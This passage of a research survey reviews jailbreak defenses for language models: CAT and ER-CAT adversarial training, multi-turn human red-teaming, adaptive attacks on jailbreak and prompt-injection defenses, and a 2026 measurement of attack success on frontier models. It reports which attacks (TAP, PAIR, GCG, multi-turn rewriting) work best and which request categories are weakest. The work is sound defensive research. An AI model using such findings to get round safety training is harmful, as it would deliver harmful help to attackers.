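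This result makes CAT's success less mysterious but does not explain it in real language models. It gives only an upper bound on the error, and the O(1) term does not shrink as ε grows. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may change with ε. The proof also does not cover anything like a PAIR prompt, which replaces the whole request.

Fu and Wang also tested CAT on six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and trying each jailbreak prompt five times. CAT made GCG and PAIR less successful on all six. On Vicuna 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% and PAIR's from 64.4% to 7.8%. But CAT could severely reduce a model's usefulness. A judge model preferred Mistral 7B's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT and 16% of the time after.

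The theory suggests that very large and very small singular values both hurt robustness. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty that evens them out, and called the result ER-CAT. On Vicuna, it raised the preference rate from 37% under CAT to 65%, but GCG's success rate also rose by about four points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%.

These results only weakly support the theory. ER-CAT also put a fifth as much weight on resisting attacks as CAT did, which alone could have made the models more useful. Making the new penalty up to five times stronger had no consistent effect. Fu and Wang did not test R2D2.

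### Human attackers and adaptive attacks

These comparisons all relied mainly on existing automated attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defended models through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes and unlimited messages. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the results.

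Li and colleagues did not test R2D2, because they excluded defenses optimized against a particular attack. The most relevant of the four defenses they tested is latent adversarial training, which is related to CAT but perturbs the model's hidden layers instead of its embeddings. Six automated attacks combined broke it on 10% of requests, and human testers broke it on 75.4%. The corresponding rates were 8.3% and 51.7% for a defense based on circuit breakers, and 68.3% and 87.9% for a third defense. The fourth was a commercial model whose developers had reported success rates of 7.9% for an attack on its embeddings and 0% for AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR. The testers broke it on 70.4% of requests.

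More than 90% of the successful attacks took more than one message. This doesn't show how much the extra messages helped, because the testers could also use their own judgment and change their approach more freely. Li and colleagues advise against comparing the human and automated success rates directly. Still, their results show that a low success rate for automated attacks, even when several are combined, is poor evidence that a model will resist a determined person.

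In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* applied much stronger attacks to 12 published defenses. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads, such as an email. The researchers chose and tuned attacks for each defense, using gradients, reinforcement learning and automated search, and held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero.

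R2D2 was not among the 12 defenses. Three of them involved training on attacks, and all three failed. The paper attributes this to training on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. It argues that training on attacks has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks are optimized as the model learns, and then only to the kinds of attack used. R2D2, CAT and MixAT all train in this way, so the three failures don't show how these methods would fare. The paper's evidence for the distinction comes from image classifiers. For language models, the closest evidence is the human testers' success against latent adversarial training.

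### Frontier models in 2026

R2D2 and its successors are small research models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three large commercial models from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

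| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

TAP was the strongest attack against all three models. Fixed disguises hardly ever worked, so these models, like R2D2, were much more vulnerable to fluent rewriting than to strange-looking text. Rewriting succeeded far less often than it did against R2D2 in HarmBench, but the requests, judges and attacker models all differed. Franco could only send the models messages, so the study includes no GCG attack on them.

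The single-digit averages hide much higher rates for some kinds of request. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of the combined TAP and PAP attacks that requested help with psychological manipulation. The averages are also probably too low, because the judges saw only answers that an automated scorer had flagged, and the PAIR tests covered only some of the requests.

Part of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty responses, which it did for 44% of the TAP and PAP prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got an answer, TAP's success rates were much closer together, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

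Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and the least robust overall. It was much easier to persuade than Fable 5, yet TAP's success rate on requests involving child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which may explain some of the higher attack success rates but is unlikely to explain the drop.
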